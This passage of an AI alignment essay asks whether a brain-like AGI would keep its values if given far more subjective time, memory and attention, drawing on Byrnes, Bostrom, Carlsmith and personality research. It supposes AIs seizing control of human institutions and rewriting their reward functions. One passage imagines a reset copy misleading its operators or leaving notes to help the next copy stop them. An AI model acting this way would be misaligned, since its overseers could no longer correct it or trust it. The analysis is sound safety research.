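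Yudkowsky thinks a cleanly designed, modular AI could upgrade itself many times without going wrong. He is pessimistic about human brains, and a brain-like AGI would fall somewhere in between. The more faithfully its designers copy the brain, the more they can learn from human behaviour, but the more likely the copy is to share the brain's intolerance of changes to its parts.

Extra subjective time looks like the safest enlargement from this point of view. If programmers speed up every part of the AI by the same factor, the parts stay in proportion to each other, but not to the world. Suppose the girl shows her friend a drawing and the friend grins a second later. If the girl thinks at 1,000 times human speed, that second lasts about 17 subjective minutes. By then she may be thinking about lunch, so her brain could credit the grin to lunch instead of the drawing.

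The AI would then learn something different from the same Approval Reward, even though nobody had changed the reward function. Programmers could probably prevent this by slowing the AI down for conversations, or by matching each reward to the thought that earned it, but they would have to realise they needed to. An adult like Ruth might also be less vulnerable than a child, because she can imagine other people's approval at her own speed.

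### Learning changes what a mind wants

In a chess program with a fixed goal, extra time adds only information and means. The program looks further ahead and finds better moves, but its goal is still to win. A mind with continual learning can come to want other things during that extra time.

The four researchers who proposed neuromorphic AGI in 2017 later studied how this could happen. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes two kinds of change that can happen without deliberate editing of the mind. In "motivation drift", an agent's preferences change, as when somebody learns to like mushrooms. This happens easily in people because anything that predicts a reward can become rewarding. It is how people come to want money, and how some come to spend their time collecting stamps while their neighbours go hungry. In "representation drift", the agent reinterprets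 the world and so applies its old goals differently. For example, somebody who believes in protecting pets might decide that cows should count as pets.

Hardwiring an AI's goals would prevent motivation drift, because nothing new could become a goal by association, but Herd and colleagues argue that it makes representation drift more dangerous. For example, an AI with the fixed goal of making people happy may at first pursue it in ordinary ways and seem benevolent. As it learns more about happiness, it may conclude that forcing heroin on everyone would make them happier.

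Motivation spreads from one thing to another, which gives people odd new hobbies but also gives their values some protection when their beliefs change. A Christian who helps the poor in order to obey God may keep helping them after she stops believing. In Herd and colleagues' account, this is because helping became rewarding in its own right while she believed. They cite a similar proposal by Richard Loosemore, in which so many concepts carry motivation that a change in the meaning of one can't move the whole system very far.

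They conclude that copying the human motivation system would be both easier and safer than hardwiring goals. That may well be good design advice, but it counts against the premise. In a mind that works this way, motives are formed partly from information, so a thousand years of new information could change them considerably. The mind would also choose much of that information itself. Herd and colleagues point out that an agent can alter its picture of the world by choosing its surroundings, or by directing its learning and attention, until its goals seem fulfilled when they aren't.

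A defender of the hopeful argument can accept all this and claim only that the changes would mostly be good. If a woman learns how a factory farm works and stops eating chicken, her earlier self might well endorse the change. Many changes that come from learning are like that. But people also become fanatics gradually, by reading one plausible book after another, without any new innate drives. So the defender needs a reason to expect that a particular mind's learning will change it for the better, which is much harder to show than that learning doesn't change motives.

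### Good motives with better means

Suppose that the AI's motives do stay good. Appealing to intelligence in general doesn't settle what follows, because a cleverer mind might see more clearly that cruelty is wrong, or it might conclude that its own scruples are unfounded.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" supports neither of them. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for complicated motives, or an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long.

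Bostrom illustrates the idea with Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom likewise allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but says a superb planner could lack the faculty needed to understand them.

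So intelligence needn't correct bad aims or spoil good ones, since a kind superintelligence is also possible. But the thesis is about which minds could exist, and it doesn't predict how a particular mind will change as it gains time and memory. In a brain-like AGI, intelligence and aims are connected, because the experience that makes it more capable also shapes its desires.

Greater means can lead to worse conduct even when motives stay the same. Some of a decent person's motives do little harm only because she has little power to act on them. Ruth is fond of her friends, so she drives them to the airport and remembers their birthdays. If she ran all the hospitals in a city, the same affection might lead her to move them up the waiting list, and strangers would wait longer for operations. This would be a case of exposure, which her neighbours couldn't have predicted from how she looked after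 their keys.

Herd and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that most people are "(arguably) benevolent enough" that, given nearly unlimited power and productive capacity, they would probably make others much better off materially. They also expect these people to prevent nuclear war and engineered plagues. This judgement about human nature is untested, since no one has had such power. It also leaves out much of what people care about, because a ruler could make everyone rich without ever letting them vote.

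Jilk cites Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, which gives a 54% chance of one by 2100. He thinks a well-disposed AGI may be humanity's only hope of surviving such threats. To succeed, he says, it would probably have to exert some control over human behaviour and institutions. Humans would no longer be at the top, and he thinks they may have to get used to that. Others would call this outcome a seizure of power, however kind the AGI was. So the claim that conduct would be "at least as good" depends partly on whether good conduct includes leaving people in charge of their own affairs.

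### Ledgers and libraries

Institutions have already extended people's memory and attention a great deal. A library holds more than any reader could learn, a tax office can keep track of millions of people, and a court can follow a dispute for longer than any of its judges will live. None of this seems to have made people less decent than their illiterate ancestors. Perhaps an AI could also gain that much memory and attention without becoming less decent.

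This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that more memory must corrupt a mind. But people who use libraries still think about only a few things at a time, get tired, and die after eighty years or so. Institutions also consist of many such people, who can object, resign or talk to a journalist, while a single enlarged mind has no separate members who could do so.

People have also used writing for bad purposes as readily as for good ones, such as abolitionist pamphlets. Account books helped plantation owners profit from the labour of people they might never meet, and the owners needed no new innate drives to use them this way. It is hard to tell whether writing made people better or worse on balance, because wealth, law and religion were changing too. The fact that people didn't evidently become less decent is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't.

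### If humans can do it

In the 2026 notes, Byrnes gives a broader reason for hope. He argues that if humans can do things that eventually lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

It is hard to dispute that this is possible, since it would be odd if kindness could lead to a good future only when it ran on neurons. But that doesn't make a good future likely. Byrnes adds that some humans are helping while others are making things worse, so designers need to know why adults turn out so differently. He suspects that much of the variation comes from differences in the strength of people's innate drives, and he plans to look for evidence in research on personality.

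The argument also supports human-like AI much better than it supports enlargement. If human-like AGIs can reach a good future because they resemble us, each enlargement weakens the reason to expect one, because it makes them less like us. Any good future that humans reach will also be the work of many generations, with children who disagree with their parents and eventually replace them. A single mind that thinks for a thousand years would not go through that process.

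Human values will keep changing even if nobody ever builds AGI, and Byrnes points out that his dilemma about whether to lock values in applies to the human future as well. If an enlarged AI's values drifted no more than a civilisation's do over the same number of years, that drift wouldn't make it uniquely dangerous. But if the AI ran at 1,000 times human speed, the people around it would have very little time to respond.

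### A hundred approvals

Enlargement might not have to happen all at once. Developers could give Ruth a thousand years in a hundred steps of ten years each. Before each step, the current Ruth would examine a trial copy that had already taken it, and would approve the step only if the copy's values were close enough to her own. If she began as a good judge of character and every later Ruth was one too, it might seem that none of them could approve a terrible change.

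The trouble is that "close enough" can add up. Suppose that the test consists of 1,000 moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers, and that a copy passes if it agrees with the current Ruth on at least 990 of them. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the pattern of the small differences. The table gives the percentage of answers on which each later Ruth would agree with the original:

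| Pattern of change | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 answers change at random at each step, and can change back | 99% | 91% | 68% | 57% |
| 10 new answers change at each step, and none change back | 99% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 new answers change at first, then a tenth fewer at each step | 99% | 93% | 90% | 90% |

Every copy in the table passes the test. With random changes, the last Ruth agrees with the original only a little more often than chance. With steady changes in one direction, she gives the opposite answer to every question. If the changes shrink quickly enough, her values settle close to where they started. The developers can't tell from the approvals alone which of these is happening, because every copy gets the same score in the first two cases.

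In the second case, Ruth's original self didn't even endorse the change. She accepted the second Ruth, who accepted the third, and so on, but nobody asked the original Ruth about the last one. Endorsement doesn't pass down a chain like this, just as trusting a friend doesn't commit you to trusting everyone your friend's friends trust.

Assuming that the changes are random may also be too hopeful, because the judge changes along with the person she is judging. If one Ruth becomes slightly more relaxed about lying, she will be slightly more relaxed about the next Ruth's lies. Judges also make honest mistakes. If each of a hundred steps had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the current Ruth missed, the chance of at least one missed fault would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

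The developers could have both the original Ruth and the latest version judge every copy. That would limit the total change to what the original could accept, but it would also rule out any improvement she couldn't understand, as with the teenager and the man of 35. They could also use versions from ten steps back as judges, which might catch a steady trend that neighbouring versions would miss, although those judges would eventually drift too.

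Small steps have the advantage that people can stop after any of them. Outsiders can judge Ruth by how she treats them, without relying on the judgment of any version of her. This works for faults that show up quickly, but not for the slow kinds of madness that Yudkowsky describes. Checking also takes time. At 1,000 times human speed, a ten-year step lasts less than four days. If people spent a month checking Ruth's behaviour after each step, the hundred checks would take more than eight years, compared with one year for all of her thinking. A developer with competitors would be under a lot of pressure to shorten the checks.

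## Far more time to reflect

The hundred checks on Ruth would hardly matter if long thought didn't change her values. Some kinds of mind probably would keep their values. An AI that wants one thing and plans well has a reason to keep wanting it, however long it runs. If Byrnes is right about where people's values come from, a mind with human social drives mostly lacks that reason, so a thousand years of reflection may change the more human-like AI most.

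### Why a goal-seeker keeps its goals

Suppose an AI wants only to cure cancer, and can predict its own behaviour well enough to see that it would stop working on a cure if it lost interest. That would be bad by its present goal, so it avoids anything likely to change that goal. Its designers don't have to add a second goal of staying the same. An AI that wanted paperclips would reason the same way. This is an example of instrumental convergence, in which very different goals give an agent the same reasons for certain actions, such as gathering resources or protecting its goals.

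In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes adds that an AI whose programmers had often changed its reward function wouldn't get used to the changes, because it always plans with its current desires. He also says it protects those desires rather than the reward function. For example, an AI that had come to want reward for its own sake would gladly rewrite its reward function to return infinity, while making sure that it kept wanting reward.

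If an AI had two goals, one of them might eventually defeat the other. Byrnes tentatively expects it to keep both. Suppose an AI likes making gardens and paintings, with diminishing returns on each, so that its satisfaction is the natural logarithm (ln) of the number of gardens plus the natural logarithm of the number of paintings. It has 100 days and can make one garden or one painting a day:

50 gardens and 50 paintings: ln 50 + ln 50 ≈ 7.8

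99 gardens and 1 painting: ln 99 + ln 1 ≈ 4.6

Giving up painting altogether would be infinitely bad on this scale. The AI therefore does not want to lose either desire, and more thought would only make it a better gardener and painter.

### Wanting to want

People, by contrast, can crave sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they enjoyed it. Byrnes thinks these wishes come mostly from Approval Reward. Like the girl who imagined her friend seeing her as honest, Ruth imagines how people she admires would see her. So the desires she endorses are roughly the ones that would impress them if they could read her mind.

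This gives her no particular reason to keep her current desires. The cancer AI protects its goal because of what the goal will bring about, whereas Ruth's endorsed desires depend on what seems admirable to her. If the people she admires think well of those who grow and change their minds, she will want to do the same. She distinguishes growth from brainwashing, but her idea of the difference can also change, as long as each change looks like growth at the time.

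When she reflects, she can then act on the desires she is proud of to curb the urges she isn't proud of, much as someone who wants to drink less stops keeping wine in the house. Byrnes expects an AI with Approval Reward to change at least as much as people do when they reflect, and perhaps more, because it would probably have more ways to alter itself.

That would be good news if people always took pride in being kind. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. The respectable people he knows all approve of slavery, so he thinks he ought to turn Jim in, but his affection for Jim stops him. In Byrnes's terms, Huck's sympathy is the urge, and turning Jim in is what he wants to want. If Huck had spent a few more years trying to become the person he thought he should be, he might have become less kind.

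Some forces do preserve desires. Byrnes points out that people's values affect whom they admire, which then affects their values, and that this loop can mildly lock values in. People also want to impress real people in the future. That desire is about how the future turns out, so they have the same reason to protect it as the cancer AI has to protect its goal. The wish for other people to be happy, which comes from Sympathy Reward, should work the same way.

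A mind with both social drives would therefore have some desires that protect themselves and others that don't. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue with himself worries that an AI that wanted both to maximize everyone's pleasure and to respect social norms might slowly shift the norms until they allowed it to do what it wanted. The optimist replies that the part of the AI that cares about norms could notice this and object. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable.

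One reader of Byrnes's essay described changing the loop on purpose. The reader had been "pathologically selfless" and replaced the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional type they chose. Afterwards they took pride in selfish acts and hardly reacted to the deaths of loved ones, a result they called a mess. Nobody can check this anonymous account, but if it is accurate, a person can change their values a great deal just by changing whose approval they imagine.

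### Two models of drift

How much a mind would change in a thousand years depends on whether the changes add up or something pulls it back. Two simple models show how much this matters. Their numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose we score a mind's commitment to honesty on a scale where 0 is its starting point and 1 is one standard deviation among human adults, roughly the gap between an average person and a noticeably honest or dishonest one. Each decade moves the mind by a random amount, with a spread (again a standard deviation) of 0.1. If nothing pulls it back, this is a random walk. The spread of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, and a thousand years contains 100 decades:

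0.1 × √100 = 1.0

In the other model, the mind's innate drives remove 10% of its distance from the starting point each decade, before the next random change. Each decade therefore multiplies the variance, which is the square of the spread, by 0.9², or 0.81, and adds 0.1², or 0.01. The variance stops growing when these two effects balance:

variance = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.053

spread = √0.053 ≈ 0.23

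| Model | 10 years | 80 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 10% pull back each decade | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The random walk and the model with a pull look much the same over a human lifetime. A random walk with slightly smaller steps, of 0.073 per decade, would have the same spread at 80 years as the model with a pull, but its spread would reach 0.73 after 1,000 years. The pull is also so slow that half of any change would remain 66 years later, so people could have such a pull without anyone noticing.

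A steady push in one direction could matter more than random changes. A push of 0.02 per decade would move the mind by 0.16 in 80 years, but by 2.0 in a thousand years if nothing resisted it. With the 10% pull, the mind would move by only 0.2, because at that point the pull would cancel the push.

Byrnes suggests that people with infinite time and familiarity with different cultures might settle into whichever culture suited their disposition best. If so, an AI with fixed drives should keep returning to much the same values. Developers could test this by giving copies of one mind different experiences. If the copies stopped diverging after a while, or a mind went back to its old values after an upheaval, that would be evidence that the drives pull values back. Evidence that values instead drift in a random walk would be that the copies kept diverging and small early accidents had lasting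 effects.

Even a real pull might not hold values in place. Innate drives may make Ruth want the approval of people she admires without determining whom she admires, so the point her values are pulled towards could move. If that point wandered by 0.05 per decade, its spread would be 0.5 after a thousand years, and Ruth's values would follow it.

Byrnes's optimist has another reason to doubt the random walk. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could see where its values were heading and preserve the ones it cared about. That would probably help with sudden changes. But the AI would only correct changes it noticed and disliked, and a mind whose values have drifted usually likes its new values.

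### How much people change in a lifetime

The best long-term evidence is about personality, which is related to values but not the same. In *Patterns of Mean-Level Change in Personality Traits Across the Life Course* (2006), Brent Roberts, Kate Walton and Wolfgang Viechtbauer combined 92 samples from studies that measured the same people more than once. On average, people became more conscientious, more emotionally stable and more socially confident, especially between the ages of 20 and 40. Agreeableness increased only later in life. People changed more in longer studies, as both models would predict.

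Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues updated this work in *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), using newer studies of about 240,000 people. They found slightly less change over the whole lifespan than earlier estimates had suggested, but a larger increase in emotional stability. They also examined whether people kept their positions relative to each other, such as whether someone more conscientious than others at one age was still more conscientious later. This stability increased until about age 25 and then levelled off.

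The average adult changes slowly, and mostly for the better. But the average change can be small even when some people change a lot in opposite directions. Some of the improvement may also come from having a job or raising children, which a mind thinking alone for centuries wouldn't do.

People look less stable over the longest intervals. In 1950, teachers rated 1,208 Scottish fourteen-year-olds on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Mathew Harris and colleagues traced some of them for *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016). At 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The researchers found no significant correlation between the early and late ratings, although a more complex analysis found some stability in moods. The true stability could be higher, because fourteen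 is young and a teacher and a pensioner may judge perseverance differently. Still, the result counts against the view that character is fixed early.

People also expect to change less than they do. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than slightly younger people predicted. People would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

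Part of that gap could come from faulty memory. But the personality changes people remembered were close to those another study found by testing people ten years apart. An AI with the same illusion could sincerely assure its developers after 100 years that its values had settled, and again after 900. Its foresight would do little to protect it against changes it didn't expect.

No human sample covers more than one lifetime, so all this evidence falls within the first 80 or so years of the table, where the two models are hardest to tell apart.

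### Long solitude

A fast AI might also spend most of its thousand years with very little company. Suppose Ruth normally notices 50 reactions from other people each day. If she ran at 1,000 times human speed and still got 50 reactions per calendar day, she would get one every 20 subjective days. The rest of her Approval Reward would have to come from her imagination. Byrnes's pessimist thinks this would be dangerous, because people start to behave strangely or badly without social contact.

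Prison studies give some support to this. In a 2003 review of research on solitary confinement, the psychologist Craig Haney described his interviews with 100 randomly chosen prisoners in an isolation unit at Pelican Bay, California. About nine in ten reported anxiety, and about four in ten reported hallucinations. He had no matched comparison group. *A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation* (2013), by Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues, included comparison groups and followed 247 men in Colorado for a year. On average, the isolated men didn't deteriorate more than the others, and most groups improved a little at first. Critics objected that the study relied on questionnaires and that some of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation.

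People respond very differently to isolation in a small group. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed inside a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues (2014) found that two of the men accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported. One man had symptoms of depression nearly every week, while two had no apparent problems. Choosing the right temperament for an AI might therefore help a lot.

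None of these studies measured whether people's values changed, but the case of Christopher Knight comes closer. He lived alone in the Maine woods for 27 years and, by his account, said only one word to anyone in that time. He survived by burgling cabins about a thousand times. He later told the journalist Michael Finkel that he had always known the burglaries were wrong and had taken no pleasure in them. He also said he had lost his identity, because "there was no audience, no one to perform for." If his account is honest, he still had a sense of right and wrong after losing his sense of who he was, though it didn't stop him from burgling cabins. He had also chosen to be alone, so he may have needed other people's approval less than most people do.

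Designers could make solitude easier for an AI. Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own brain circuit, and he sees no use for that circuit in aligning an AI. An AI without it might be comfortable alone, but it would have no one else to tell it when it had gone wrong, and it might not feel the lack. Designers could instead give the AI companions that think at the same speed. It would then get real reactions, but the whole group could drift together, as isolated sects sometimes do.

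### People who reflect for a living

Professional ethicists have spent much more time than most people thinking about how to live. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about topics such as voting, giving to charity, replying to students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some answers against records. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any issue.

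The clearest gap between belief and conduct was over meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists considered it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to make moral judgements much steadier either. People often judge a moral dilemma differently depending on which similar dilemma they saw first. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested 324 professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public, and found order effects of about the same size in every group. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, so they may have based their theories partly on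 which case they happened to see first. In a 2015 follow-up, the two researchers made people pause and consider other ways of describing each case. This didn't reduce the effects, though the pause was very short compared with a thousand years.

Reflection can change behaviour. In a 2020 study, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. The researchers had campus receipts for 495 of them. The share of larger food purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. It isn't clear which part of the teaching caused the drop, or how long it would have lasted without further discussion.

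Decades of unusual arguments don't seem to have made the ethicists behave terribly, but their appetites and habits probably limited how far they acted on their conclusions. A philosopher who decides that eating meat is wrong may still eat bacon because she likes it. An AI with better control over its urges might act on more of its conclusions, including any bad ones.

### What ideal reflection would find

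Some writers on AI want to rely on very long reflection. Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean giving an AI its goal by describing a process that would find the right one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make this precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Roughly, his AI would aim at whatever a particular person would eventually decide on, given a powerful computer and an enormous amount of time to think. He didn't consider this an adequate way to control an AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results. *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the value of a possible world as how good someone would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

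This approach is attractive because nobody needs to know the person's conclusion in advance, but it only works if the reflection reaches one. In the random-walk model, the reflection never settles, so the answer depends on when somebody stops it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is a single best process. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that serve a purpose he can't understand. It tells him that the patterns are something like happiness, but probably not conscious. The present Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, and his enlarged self considers this preference a ridiculous mistake. If there are no independent moral facts to decide between them, it is hard to say whether the larger mind has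 understood something or gone wrong.

Carlsmith raises the same problem with a novel that turns altruists into egoists without telling them anything false. Altruists who haven't read it would call it brainwashing, while those it has converted would call it a revelation. We might be suspicious of any influence that could have persuaded us of anything, but people come to love whichever home town they grow up in, and most of us don't consider that brainwashing. He concludes that people can't simply defer to an idealised self, and have to choose for themselves what to become.

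Wei Dai's worry applies whether or not there are moral facts. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he compares human values to a machine-learning system, which can produce strange answers on inputs unlike its training data. Even well-meaning AIs might give people so much power, or put them in such strange situations, that people's moral development couldn't keep up. Applying their values might then produce essentially random answers. He has also suggested that people would be safer thinking as brain emulations in a familiar and supportive place, with company and protection from manipulation. That might well help, but careful thought can be unsettling even there. Byrnes thinks armchair philosophy could severely change how an AI understands the world.

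Reflection may also leave bad values in place. A sadist who is ashamed of enjoying other people's pain might use the extra time to get rid of that pleasure, but one who regards pity as weakness wouldn't want to. Fanatics are similarly resistant because they regard doubt as a sin or a betrayal, so they avoid thoughts that might change their minds. They can still be careful thinkers, and careful reasoning can lead other people to frightening conclusions too. Thomas Aquinas, one of the most systematic thinkers of the Middle Ages, argued that the blessed in heaven would be able to see the suffering of the damned and would be happier for it.

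An AI that starts out as decent as Ruth should be at less risk of this. Its designers could also leave out spite, but not the reasoning that leads from a love of justice to a belief in hell. A defender of long reflection could rightly reply that acting on our present values without further thought is dangerous too. That is a good reason to let a mind think, but not to put it in charge of the world when it has finished. If Ruth came back after a thousand years with a surprising view about justice, people could hear her arguments without giving her the power to act on them.

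### A thousand years in short lives

Dividing the work among copies would allow long thought without a very old thinker. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of brain emulations that often make short-lived copies of themselves for particular tasks. Developers could similarly start each copy of Ruth from the same saved state, let her work for a week, have her leave notes for the next copy and then end the run. A thousand years of work would take about 52,000 copies. Resetting one Ruth every week would have the same effect.

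In the random-walk model, a week's drift has a spread of only about 0.004. Each copy would also judge the notes by the original Ruth's values. If the notes had gradually come to recommend lying to patients, a fresh copy would probably be shocked, whereas a single Ruth whose own views had changed in the same gradual way might not notice anything odd.

The notes can still drift even when the copies don't. They would also get too long to read. If each copy added one page and read at two minutes a page, then after 3,000 copies, or about 58 years of work, reading all the notes would take 100 hours. That is most of a copy's waking week, so later copies would have to rely on summaries by earlier ones, who would decide what to leave out. And if a bad argument could persuade Ruth within a week, it would probably persuade every copy who read it.

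Much of what people gain from long experience also can't be written down. Reading a surgeon's notes doesn't make someone a surgeon, and a mathematician may need to work on a problem for years before seeing what matters about it. A copy who lasted a week would never develop that kind of judgement. She would also miss the moral growth that takes years, such as the patience that some people learn only by caring for someone difficult.

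Longer lives would be a compromise. A hundred copies living for ten years each could also do a thousand years of work, and each would end with a drift of about 0.1. With 25 copies living for 40 years each, the drift would be 0.2. Forty extra years would keep Ruth within the range of human lifespans, so evidence from human lives would still be relevant. Those copies could learn a profession, but they still couldn't finish a line of thought that one mind would have to hold for centuries, if such lines of thought exist.

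Resets would also make Ruth harder to deal with. Someone who confided in her on Friday would meet a copy on Monday who had only read about it, and any promise would depend on a new copy honouring what an old one wrote down. If the copies are conscious, ending them might be a serious wrong. Ruth might also accept being ended in principle but not want it on the last evening. She would then have a reason to mislead the people running the computer, or to leave something in her notes that would help the next copy stop them.

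## Far more working memory and attention

Splitting a thousand years of work among copies of Ruth gives a project more time, but each copy can still hold only about four things in mind at once. Suppose developers instead let one Ruth hold four hundred, and stay with a problem for as long as she wanted. Her innate drives would be the same, but she could carry out schemes too complicated for any human to keep track of. If she had been honest partly because elaborate lies were too hard, she might not stay honest.

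### Whether limits explain decency

Over the centuries, human planning has produced science and the whole world economy, yet most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks this is because evolution gave them social instincts. Another view is that people keep to the rules because they can't hold a long enough plan in mind to get round them, so any mind with more working memory would become ruthless. Byrnes agrees with part of this view. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that a system that searches for actions to bring about some outcome will be ruthless by default.

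*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* rejects the idea that people behave well only because they aren't smart or reflective enough to do otherwise. An eighteen-year-old can decide to become a doctor in fifteen years and sign up for a chemistry class the same week. It argues that Approval Reward gets her to the class, because she already enjoys telling her friends about the plan, or imagining telling them. Similarly, someone saving up for a car feels proud of saving months before getting the car.

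Byrnes adds that people rarely start a long plan without some approval for the first step, and that others are suspicious when they do. His example is "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. People who first hear of this often assume that the donor really wants the salary. If he is right, social drives strongly influence which long plans people adopt, and a bigger memory wouldn't remove that influence.

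The example of high-functioning sociopaths partly supports his view. They have the same small working memory as everyone else and behave worse, so a small working memory isn't enough to make people decent. But decency might require both social drives and a small working memory, and nobody has ever had social drives without a small working memory.

In reply to another of Byrnes's essays, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a reader suggested that some people may improve the world only because of constraints such as limited intelligence. The reader said that with John von Neumann's mind, they might have chosen mathematics, where others can easily check good work, over philosophy. An AI developer couldn't safely rely on such a constraint, because somebody else could copy the design and remove the constraint. Byrnes replied that he isn't trying to copy what people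 mainly do. If a few people sometimes stick to a virtue even though those they love will despise them for it, then a brain can do that, and he can try to find out how. That is a good reason to study those people, but they all have brains of ordinary size.

Byrnes's essay gives an example of how this might work. Alex takes pride in his honesty because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would please Hugh later, but while planning it, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled. That makes the plan feel bad now, so Alex will probably drop it.

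With a larger working memory, Alex would still have the imagined Hugh. The extra memory could even help, because Alex could see a forty-step plan as a whole and notice that its harmless-looking steps added up to a trick. But Alex can't imagine Hugh's opinion of something Hugh wouldn't understand, so his picture of Hugh can guide him less as his plans go further beyond what Hugh could follow. Byrnes raises the same problem for an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and judges its plans by imitating a human supervisor who has never heard of the concepts involved.

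### Looking away

Sympathy Reward depends on attention, so people can escape the discomfort it causes. Suppose Ruth passes a man begging outside a station. She can look at her phone. She can look at his torn coat instead of his face, so that he hardly registers as a person. She can tell herself that he is a swindler, that he is nothing to do with her, or that he probably has a warm hostel to go to. Each of these would make her feel better without helping him, and each matches a way of turning sympathy off or down that Byrnes lists in *Social drives 1*.

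He finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking. He thinks they do so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, since others admire compassion. Anxiety also draws their attention back to things they would rather ignore. Love may also play a part, as may a general drive to think about other people and spend time with them.

A longer attention span would help when Ruth overlooks someone because she is tired or has six other patients, but not when she looks away on purpose. It could make looking away easier, since an AI with better control over its attention would also be better able to ignore things. If its designers removed anxiety because it interrupts long trains of thought, they might also remove something that stops people from ignoring a friend in trouble.

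### Who counts

People who look away because they don't want to see can exclude whole groups from their concern, as slave owners did. This is dehumanisation, or caring about too few beings. Anger can contribute to it, as can discomfort. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues report in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions can lead people to dehumanise other groups. Researchers often measure dehumanisation by asking people how far they think a group can feel complex emotions.

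Hostility doesn't always reverse sympathy. A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting his side to lose, which is hard to explain if a single friend-or-enemy setting reverses all sympathy. Perhaps the setting switches back when the soldier is no longer a threat, or perhaps the circuit is more complicated than Byrnes suggests.

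The opposite mistake is to care about things that can't suffer. Byrnes gives a silly example, working to improve the welfare of teddy bears, and a serious one, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that people have innate detectors for faces, human speech, ways of walking and soft touch. These reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but cases in between depend on the person and the culture. Someone might think of bees as little machines until a blog post, or a change of heart among their friends, makes them care. Byrnes also speculates that statues seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until sometime between 1300 and 800 BC.

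If that is right, learning can change who counts without any change in the drives. A mind with more memory and attention would have more chances to rethink the unclear cases, some of which involve enormous numbers. A common rough estimate is that 10 quintillion insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for each person. If Ruth came to care about an insect one-millionth as much as about a person, insects would together matter to her more than 1,000 times as much as people do. This would be a disastrous mistake if insects feel nothing, though she would be right if they suffer to that degree. A human who reached this conclusion would probably still spend most of the day thinking about other humans, partly because nobody can picture a billion insects, but an enlarged mind might come closer to picturing them.

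Byrnes is inclined to tune an AI to care specifically about people, and to have it treat animals well only to the extent that people want it to. He thinks people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. Factory farming suggests that they want it much less when it raises the price of chicken, so tuning an AI this way would prevent one mistake but risk the other.

### Eight children from Darfur

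In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and colleagues measured how people's feelings about helping children in need, and their willingness to donate, changed with the number of children. Compassion was strongest for one child and could start to decline with the second. When the researchers described several children as a single unit, the effect reversed. This looks like a memory problem, since people can picture one child, or one family, more easily than a crowd.

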